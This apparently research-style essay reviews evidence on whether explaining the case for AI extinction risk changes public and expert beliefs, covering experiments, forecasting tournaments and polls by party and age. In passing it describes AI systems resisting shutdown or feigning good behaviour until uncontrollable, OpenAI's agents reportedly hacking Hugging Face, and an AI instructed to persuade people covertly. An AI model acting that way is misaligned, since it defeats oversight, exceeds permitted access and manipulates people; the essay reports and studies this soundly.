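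For AI, the size of this pool depends on the question asked. About 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and 27% of American voters in Jain's poll thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Either figure would give organisers millions of people to invite. But the Dutch petition study found that weakly committed people were the most likely to drop out, and many people who express concern about AI in surveys are probably weakly committed. Someone who has spent ten seconds on a survey question about extinction may need a proper explanation before they would consider an invitation, or they may only need a friend who is going.

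## Does following the argument lead people to believe it?

In the invented audience of a thousand listeners, half of those who could restate the argument about AI also believed it. If the true share is close to one, campaigners can persuade people by explaining the danger well, but if it is close to zero, most people who understand the explanation will remain sceptical. Philosophers disagreed about how understanding leads to belief long before anyone worried about AI, and psychologists later tested their ideas in experiments.

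### Can people hold an idea without accepting it?

René Descartes thought understanding and belief were separate acts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the intellect presents a complete idea and the will then accepts or rejects it. On this account, a listener can understand every step of the argument about AI without deciding whether to believe it. Baruch Spinoza disagreed, and the psychologist Daniel Gilbert developed Spinoza's view into a theory in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991). As the philosopher Justin Steinberg summarises the theory, people initially accept any idea they comprehend, and rejecting it comes later and takes more effort.

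Gilbert's evidence came from experiments that distracted people as they learned which statements were true and which were false. In one experiment, participants read statements about invented words, such as "a monishna is a star", and learned a moment later whether each was true or false. When a tone distracted them at that moment, they were more likely to later remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. In another, participants read crime reports in which red type marked the false statements. Those who did a second task while reading recommended prison terms nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder.

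Other psychologists have challenged the theory. Uri Hasson and colleagues (2005) found that the effect disappeared when people could learn something from the fact that a statement was false. Someone who hears that a monishna is not a star still doesn't know what it is, whereas someone who hears that a man does not own a car can picture him without one. Steinberg says the dispute has lasted several decades.

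Even if Gilbert is right, his theory gives campaigners little help. Listeners' initial acceptance of a claim lasts only until they have the time and a reason to reconsider it, and they would accept "AI is only a tool" just as readily. The belief would be most likely to last in tired or distracted listeners, who are also the least able to follow an argument with several steps. The argument about AI takes several minutes to hear, which is long enough for listeners to doubt any of its steps.

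In *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870), the English theologian John Henry Newman distinguished "notional" assent, given to an abstract proposition, from "real" assent, given to something a person vividly imagines. He thought real assent was much more likely to affect conduct. One of his examples was the slave trade. Many people acknowledged that it was wrong, he wrote, but it took organised agitation, with countless tracts and speeches, for that acknowledgment to have a practical effect. Someone who tells a pollster that AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity may have given only notional assent, and we can't tell from the number alone. Newman's example also fits the organisation view, since he credits a campaign with making the belief effective.

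### The case of evolution

Evolution is a useful comparison because researchers can score people's understanding against a well-established theory that many Americans reject. In the 2012 General Social Survey, 48% of respondents said it was true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. In another randomly chosen group, whose question began with the words "according to the theory of evolution", 72% said it was true. So about a quarter of Americans apparently knew what the theory claims but did not accept it.

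Many people also accept evolution without understanding it. Natural selection works because individuals within a species differ and some leave more offspring than others. The psychologist Andrew Shtulman (2006) found that many people instead imagine a whole species changing together, as if every moth in a sooty wood had offspring slightly darker than itself. He found little relation between accepting evolution and understanding how it works.

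Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2018) reached a different result in *No Missing Link*. They gave a detailed knowledge test to a representative sample of Americans and found that people who knew more about evolution were more likely to accept it, even after adjusting for religion and politics.

Part of the difference probably comes from who took the tests. Much of the earlier research used students, who have had similar lessons and so differ less in knowledge than the public does. If the correlation between knowledge and acceptance were 0.4 in the whole population, it would be about 0.2 among students whose knowledge varies half as much, and a small study could easily miss it. The tests also measured different things. Shtulman tested whether people understood the mechanism, which few do, while a broader test can also distinguish people who know some of the facts from people who know almost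 none.

Weisberg and colleagues' result is still a correlation. People who reject evolution for religious reasons may have avoided learning about it, and adjusting for how religious they are may not fully correct for this. The result also may not apply to AI, because people who learn about evolution also learn that nearly all biologists accept it, while people who learn about the risk of extinction from AI soon find that experts disagree.

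### Estimates before and after hearing the argument

The most detailed study of people hearing the argument in person took place at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing, before the audience asked questions. The average estimate rose by about six points, but Kestin and Soares found that newcomers changed their estimates much more than people who already knew the subject.

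| How much they had heard or read before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The information view attributes this pattern to newcomers hearing something new when experts did not. If hearing the argument permanently raised people's estimates, attendees who had already heard a great deal about it should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity and estimates before the event. The effect may fade, or newcomers who choose to attend a talk about extinction may be unusually worried to begin with.

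The figures for experts rest on two people who lowered their estimates, so they are weak evidence that expertise makes people resist the argument. Attendees rated their earlier familiarity after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known. They also gave their estimates by choosing among seven ranges, so moving up one range in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points. Newcomers' average rise of 12 points would result if three in five of them moved up one such range and the rest didn't move.

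Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpreted this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour could make people more confident even if they hadn't followed his argument.

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory found a rise of similar size with much shorter material. She showed ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands a news article or video about the danger. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did. On average, 40% of participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction afterwards, or mentioned it for the first time. Like the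 Harvard survey, this study had no control group, and participants could easily guess which answer she hoped for. Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted.

A less formal series of four polls, covering about 570 Americans, found much smaller changes. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main poll of 500 people, which omitted the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

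Some of this movement was noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, claiming only that AI would contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music. If so, an argument's rating is a poor guide to whether people take it as a reason to fear extinction.

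The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, while the average participant had started at 24%. A person who trusts experts and learns that they are less worried than she is should lower her estimate, so participants may have understood the argument and lowered their estimates because of it, even though it was meant to raise them.

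The randomised experiments by Roniger and by Hoes and Gilardi, which had control groups, also found that reading about the danger made people rate it as greater. So hearing the case probably raises belief somewhat among people who agree to listen. None of these studies tested whether participants could restate the case, so the people whose belief rose may have been those who followed the argument or those most impressed by its tone.

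### Experts who have never met the argument

AI researchers are better placed than the public to judge the technical steps, yet they disagree widely about the conclusion. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean pulled up by a minority who gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to the same question from 241 AI models varied far less, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were probably trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is little evidence about who is right.

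One explanation for the experts' disagreement is that many of them have never studied the argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The claim is central to the argument because it explains why a system might resist correction even if nobody designed it to be hostile.

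Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the idea. His detailed results are less stark: 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even so, most of these experts could not have explained this central step of the argument in its usual terms.

Experts who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were also somewhat less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

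Worry could equally lead people to read about AI safety, or a person's job could explain both the knowledge and the worry. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they disagreed much more strongly than the others with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. If they also scored, say, two standard deviations higher than everyone else on knowledge of instrumental convergence, this small group alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, leaving almost no link to explain among the remaining respondents.

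People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs. That is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but fewer people knew even a little about that term. Some of those who agreed may have worked the idea out for themselves or picked it up from films.

Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about AI or other dangerous technology, or a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations. The experiment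 therefore can't show whether the argument leaves experts' views unchanged or shifts them slightly, as it seems to do with other people.

### Sceptics who spent eighty hours on it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest whose participants had certainly encountered the argument. The contest rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of good forecasting. They had months to persuade one another and mostly failed. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

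Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the argument because they had many other dangers to consider at the same time. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only AI. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the two sides read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The table gives each side's median answers.

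| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
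| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it did not cover a future in which AI takes control but leaves most people alive. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4. These three were reacting to the news, and not necessarily to their opponents' arguments.

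The two sides seemed to understand each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the results pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first claim in the worried side's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely.

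That omission could matter a lot. Suppose four things must all go wrong for AI to kill everyone, and each has a two-thirds chance of going wrong. The risk is then about 20%, which is what the worried side estimated. If each has a 19% chance, the risk is about 0.13%, close to the sceptics' figure. But if four things must instead all go right for humanity to survive, and each has a two-thirds chance of going right, the chance of survival is about 20% and the risk is about 80%. Two people can therefore understand every step and still reach very different estimates, because they disagree about whether it is catastrophe or survival that requires several things to happen together.

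The sides also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps as a way of predicting the future. This distrust is reasonable because such arguments have often been wrong, and explaining the steps better would not remove it.

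Rosenberg and colleagues found that demonstrations would change the sceptics' minds more readily than theory would. One of the best tests the participants identified was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected even that answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, they described a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and would go up to 3.4% if the event happened and down to 0.4% if it did not. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much closer to a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

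Whether their peers would change their minds by 2030 was also highly informative to both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect a reasonable inference than the group loyalty that Kahan describes. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something important, so it makes sense to follow them.

The project can't show how often people who understand the argument come to believe it, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly. People who are easily persuaded by the argument were unlikely to be among the sceptics. But the project does show that intelligent people can spend weeks on the argument, restate most of it and still think extinction this century very unlikely. This counts against the stronger form of the information view, according to which disbelief is a sign that someone hasn't properly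 heard the case.

The sceptics' persistence doesn't show that they were right, either. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the original tournament that had answers by the middle of 2025. The experts had predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters had predicted 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A good record on questions like these may also be weak evidence that a forecast for 2100 is accurate.

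Some of the gap may come from what people take a probability to mean when they know very little, rather than from their views about AI. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might have one. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether one could. Similarly, two forecasters who know exactly the same things may report very different numbers if one counts only dangers that have firm evidence and the other counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

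### Rejecting a step and missing a step

Most members of the public have not spent eighty hours on the subject, so more of their disagreement may come from misunderstanding. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and why, then sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one. Of those 342, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Another 8.8% said people would control it, and 5% said it was not capable of causing harm, often on the grounds that it has no feelings.

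The last three reasons look most like misunderstandings. Several respondents thought a computer can do only what someone programs it to do, but companies train modern AI systems on large amounts of data and cannot fully predict the results. The argument also doesn't assume that an AI has feelings, only that it pursues goals effectively. But at most about 14% of those who disagreed gave any of these three reasons, so correcting these mistakes would not address most of the stated objections.

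A person can understand the argument, think extinction from AI possible, and still want governments to deal with climate change first. Some respondents who put other priorities first also objected to comparing AI with nuclear war, so they may have been rejecting the comparison and not the concern. The "not yet" answers are harder to classify. One person might have thought about how long preparation would take and concluded that there was plenty of time, while another might never have considered that a danger can need attention before it arrives. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents treated the weakness of current systems as enough to settle the matter, without giving further reasons.

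These answers date from 2023, when one respondent pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, didn't reliably take down his text messages. AI systems can do much more now, so fewer people might give that reason today. The respondents had also read only the one-sentence statement, which contains no argument, so their replies show what people think before they hear the case. And people often make up reasons for a view they already hold. Someone who says "we can always switch it off" might accept a good reply to that and still disagree for a different reason.

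The objection that we could switch AI off also shows why it is hard to tell misunderstanding from disagreement. An advocate of the argument might put this objection down to ignorance, yet 35% of Field's experts agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Some of them may never have heard the reply that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, or to behave well until nobody can switch it off. Others may know the reply and think that engineers can deal with the problem. The survey answer doesn't distinguish between these groups, though only the first has missed a step in the argument.

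Pollsters could separate the two groups with the wording that worked for evolution. They could ask a random half of a sample whether an advanced AI would try to stop people from switching it off, and ask the other half whether it would do so according to people who fear that AI could end humanity. If many more people said yes to the second question, that would mean many people know the claim but reject it, and repeating it to them would achieve little. If few people said yes to either, the public has probably not heard this part of the argument yet.

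## Who fears that AI could end humanity, and why

Most Americans accept that AI could threaten humanity, though national pollsters rarely ask about the steps of the argument for that conclusion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned in September that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Fox News poll at the start of March, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

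Fewer people think the danger is great. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

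| View of AI | Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Could get out of control and risk humankind's future | October 2026 | 62% of voters | Reuters |
| Extremely or very concerned that it will take control of humans | March 2026 | 52% of voters | Fox News |
| High risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
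| Likely to drive humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% of voters | Jain |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | April 2023 | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | April 2023 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Likeliest cause of human extinction | April 2023 | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

### Why the answers differ so much

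Opinion may have changed since 2023, but differences in question wording alone could produce most of this range. If every American put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and from nuclear war at 20%, all of them would agree that AI could end humanity, but none would call that likely or choose AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

Questions about concern are especially hard to interpret. As Rethink Priorities points out, someone who is "very concerned" may think extinction is probable, may think it would be terrible if it happened, or may feel anxious about it. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) concludes from Quinnipiac's 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but they could put the risk at 1% or 50%. They also may not worry about it often, since 72% in the 2023 survey said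 they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects.

Setting a deadline also lowers the share of people who expect extinction. Respondents to the 2023 survey were less than half as likely to expect it within 10 years as within 50. In a YouGov poll shortly before, which set no deadline, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, though the sample and answer options also differed. Asking for a percentage can also produce unreliable answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million showed.

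People who fear for humanity's survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than an AI with the wrong goals. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Many people probably have both fears, and a forced choice records only the larger one.

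Answers about the pace of AI are even weaker evidence that people fear extinction. In a late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by Boston 25 News, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast". A truck driver quoted in the article has seen *The Terminator*, but his main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Someone worried only about losing their job could well answer "too fast".

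Even survey results on general attitudes to AI depend on the question's wording and answer options. In 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48% a few months later. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine hostile machines, and had offered fewer answers to choose from. Roser compares five surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples, and finds more negative than positive views in every one, so it is much better established that opinion leans negative than how strongly it does.

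### What the news changed

In Reuters' poll, 62% said AI could endanger humankind's future, about the same share as in August 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the hack, Quinnipiac found 53%.

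An earlier event, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, had a clearer effect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in the spring of 2022 and about 500 a year later. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect overall by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. The public also became more worried. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the timing fits ChatGPT's release well.

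The incidents of 2026 may still have changed opinion. A voter who raised her estimate of the risk from 5% to 30% after the hack would have told Reuters both times that AI could endanger humankind. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, reports an increase in concern. And 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about human survival, whereas in 2023 only 18% told YouGov that they were very concerned about AI ending the human race. The wording and methods differ, but part of this 20-point gap could well be a real increase.

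Most comparisons between countries are about AI in general. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that people in many of 24 other countries were less concerned about AI than Americans were in 2025. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people across 37 countries had mixed feelings about AI but were pessimistic about jobs and inequality.

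A Russian poll comes closer to the question of extinction. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that in early November, 59% of 1,800 Russians called fears that AI could escape human control justified, and 31% called them exaggerated. Some of the 59% may not have these fears themselves. Their share is close to the American 62%, although the two countries have very different media and politics.

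### Knowledge and use

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published up to early 2025 and found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical ones. It also found that the effects of age, sex and education on attitudes varied with the kind of AI and the social setting. So a group that dislikes AI more than others do does not necessarily fear extinction more.

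People who know more about AI generally see less risk in it. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) cite a series of German studies in which people who knew more about AI perceived less risk and more benefit. In another study they cite, graduate students in computing and analytics were more positive about AI than the American public. These findings go against the simple view that the best informed people should worry most.

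But these studies measured knowledge of the technology. In Field's survey, experts who knew a central idea of the extinction argument were somewhat more worried. Both results could hold if knowing about the technology makes people more comfortable with AI and knowing the argument makes them less so, but both are only correlations.

People's expectations of AI vary more with how much they use it. The University of Pennsylvania's polling in June and July 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 54% of American adults who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users.

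Heavy users, however, were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs (57% and 58%) and to privacy (69% and 68%). They differed more over education, where 44% of heavy users and 14% of non-users expected a positive effect. Heavy users may have a better opinion of AI mainly because they see more benefits. If so, using AI would do little to reduce a fear of extinction, though Annenberg did not ask about extinction.

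Some people may also stop using AI because they dislike it. Annenberg had surveyed nearly all the same people in February and March, and by the summer the share of non-users had risen from 16% to 21%. Non-users had become more negative (from 46% to 54%) and both light and heavy users less negative, while overall opinion had hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if some critics of AI had stopped using it. The change among non-users is small enough to be chance, but Annenberg could test this explanation by following the individuals who stopped.

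Palm and colleagues used a regression on a May 2024 survey of 1,330 Americans to try to isolate how using AI affects concern about it. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes, from faked election recordings to conscious robots, on a seven-point scale. Using a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with about a quarter of a point less concern, after adjusting for education, party, trust in science and other differences. The association is small, and the regression cannot show whether use reduces concern or concern reduces use.

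### Education, income, sex and age

In the same regression, education had no clear relationship with concern, although more educated people were more likely to think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. In *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, da Costa reports that graduates in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were both the most frequent users of AI and the most worried about losing jobs to it. This may be because graduates do more of the work that AI can now do. Education might therefore raise concern about jobs without changing concern about extinction.

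The evidence on income is inconsistent. In a Fox News poll, 59% of voters in households earning under $50,000 were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control of humans, 7 points more than voters overall. Palm and colleagues found slightly more concern among people with higher incomes, by 0.04 points for each income bracket. The questions were different, and both associations are small.

Women are more wary of AI than men are. Palm and colleagues put the difference at about a quarter of a point on their scale, as large as the association with AI use. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause in some AI research. But women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, so their support for a pause probably doesn't come from a stronger belief in superintelligence.

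Young Americans have become unusually negative about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the first time a majority of that age group was. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that younger people were more likely to expect AI to cause human extinction.

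Young people are more pessimistic about AI than their use of it would suggest. In Annenberg's survey, 37% of people aged 18 to 29 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over, but the young were much more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country (47% and 30%). Opinions about AI can't change anyone's age, so the direction of cause is clear, but we don't know which feature of being young matters. It could be the job market, the news young people see, or how long they expect to live with the results. In Russia the pattern is reversed, with 49% of people aged 18 to 29 saying that fears of losing control of AI were justified, rising to 68% of people over 60.

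### Trust in companies and government

Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore have given both answers (73 + 74 − 100), but this would be true even if the two views were unrelated. If they are related, either could lead to the other. People who distrust AI executives may doubt their promises of safety, and people who think the executives are risking human lives have good reason to distrust them.

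Palm and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale between believing that science creates new problems and believing that it can overcome almost any problem. Each step towards the optimistic end was associated with 0.17 points less concern. The most optimistic people would be about one point less concerned than the most pessimistic, which is a larger difference than for sex or use. But the question measures hope in science more than trust in any company or agency.

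Doubts about the government are common in every age group and at every level of education. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, Republicans were divided, while most Democrats and independents had doubts. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal in which party is more skeptical that the government can regulate AI effectively. Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, but Democrats had become much more hostile by 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). If trust depends on which party holds the White House, then party explains part of any association between trust and concern.

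### Party

Answers to Pew's yearly question show how quickly Democrats have overtaken Republicans in worrying about AI. The table comes from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
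| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The information view explains this well, since people in both parties were learning about the same new technology. Over the next three years, with AI constantly in the news, concern rose by another 10 points among Democrats but fell by 10 among Republicans, which the information view explains less well. The group loyalty and trust view predicts such a split if party leaders take sides, and President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has championed AI and called warnings about it a "hoax".

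Political leaders have not divided neatly into left and right, however. Reuters reports that both Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally on the hard right, have called for federal action. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, so its results don't show whether opinions about extinction divided in the same way.

The evidence conflicts on whether Republicans or Democrats are more worried about AI. In the Fox News poll of early March, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of voters overall. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans told ABC News and its partners that there was a high risk of human extinction. Democrats also gave more worried answers to other questions in the autumn. About three-quarters of them told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was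 developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Chance may have exaggerated the Fox result. Fox listed the groups most likely to be concerned, and when a pollster picks the highest figures from many small groups, some are high by luck. The wording could also matter, because "take control of humans" might worry conservatives who dislike being told what to do. Republicans' greater fear of AI taking control was not part of a general dislike of AI. When Fox News asked for a general opinion of AI in April, 53% of Republicans were favourable, compared with 43% of voters overall.

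But in October more Democrats than Republicans (68% and 55%) also saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That question is also about control, though it describes dependence on AI rather than a takeover. This makes it more plausible that opinions changed between March and October. A pollster could settle the matter by asking the same people both Fox's question and the extinction question.

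Democrats and Republicans have disagreed more about what to do about AI than about whether it is dangerous. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of AI's effects in 2022 and 2023 but disagreed about policy. Palm and colleagues found no clear relationship between party and concern in 2024, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still described AI as "not a polarized issue" based on its October 2025 survey. A 16-point gap between the parties on extinction a year later suggests this is changing. Even so, 61% of Republicans told Reuters in October that they supported stricter regulation.

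### Are the well-informed further apart?

The clearest way to test the information view against the group loyalty and trust view is to see whether the gap between the parties is wider among people who know more. Annenberg and Palm and colleagues both report results by party and by experience with AI, but not by the two combined. Annenberg could make a rough comparison with its existing data, because it asked the same 1,320 people how much they had heard about AI, which party they preferred and what effect they expected AI to have. But with that sample, it could reliably detect the pattern only if the party gap were roughly 20 points wider among people who had heard a lot.

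In Pew's surveys, concern has changed since 2023 mostly at the two ends of the political spectrum. It rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely changed. People with strong political views tend to follow politics closely, so this is roughly what Zaller's account predicts when leaders disagree, though the evidence is indirect.

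Loyalty need not explain this, though, because how dangerous a technology is depends partly on who is supposed to control it. A liberal who thinks Trump will let AI companies do as they like has reason to worry more than she did in 2023, and a conservative who trusts him has reason to worry less.

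## Does information change what people do, or only what they think?

A poll can show that people fear AI, but not whether they act on that fear. Many information campaigns assume that a message that changes what people think will also change what they do. Several large randomised trials have tested this assumption on other subjects, counting signatures, letters and donations as well as measuring opinions. None tested the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

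### Persuading people to sign

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults. They randomly gave each participant one of eight real petitions. About four in five then talked for roughly seven minutes to an AI that had been told to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group had a neutral conversation and could then sign too.

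The resulting increases in signing (12.8 and 19.7 percentage points) match or exceed those from most other methods researchers have tested on petitions, including face-to-face canvassing.

The conversations had less effect on actions that took more than a signature. Participants in the first experiment received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the average gift by 8p. Participants could also click a button up to 100 times, earning the organisation 3p a click. The conversations added an average of 2.3 clicks, or about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. These outcomes are hard to compare, but the results give little reason to think that a conversation that persuades someone to sign a petition would also persuade them to spend an evening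 working for the cause.

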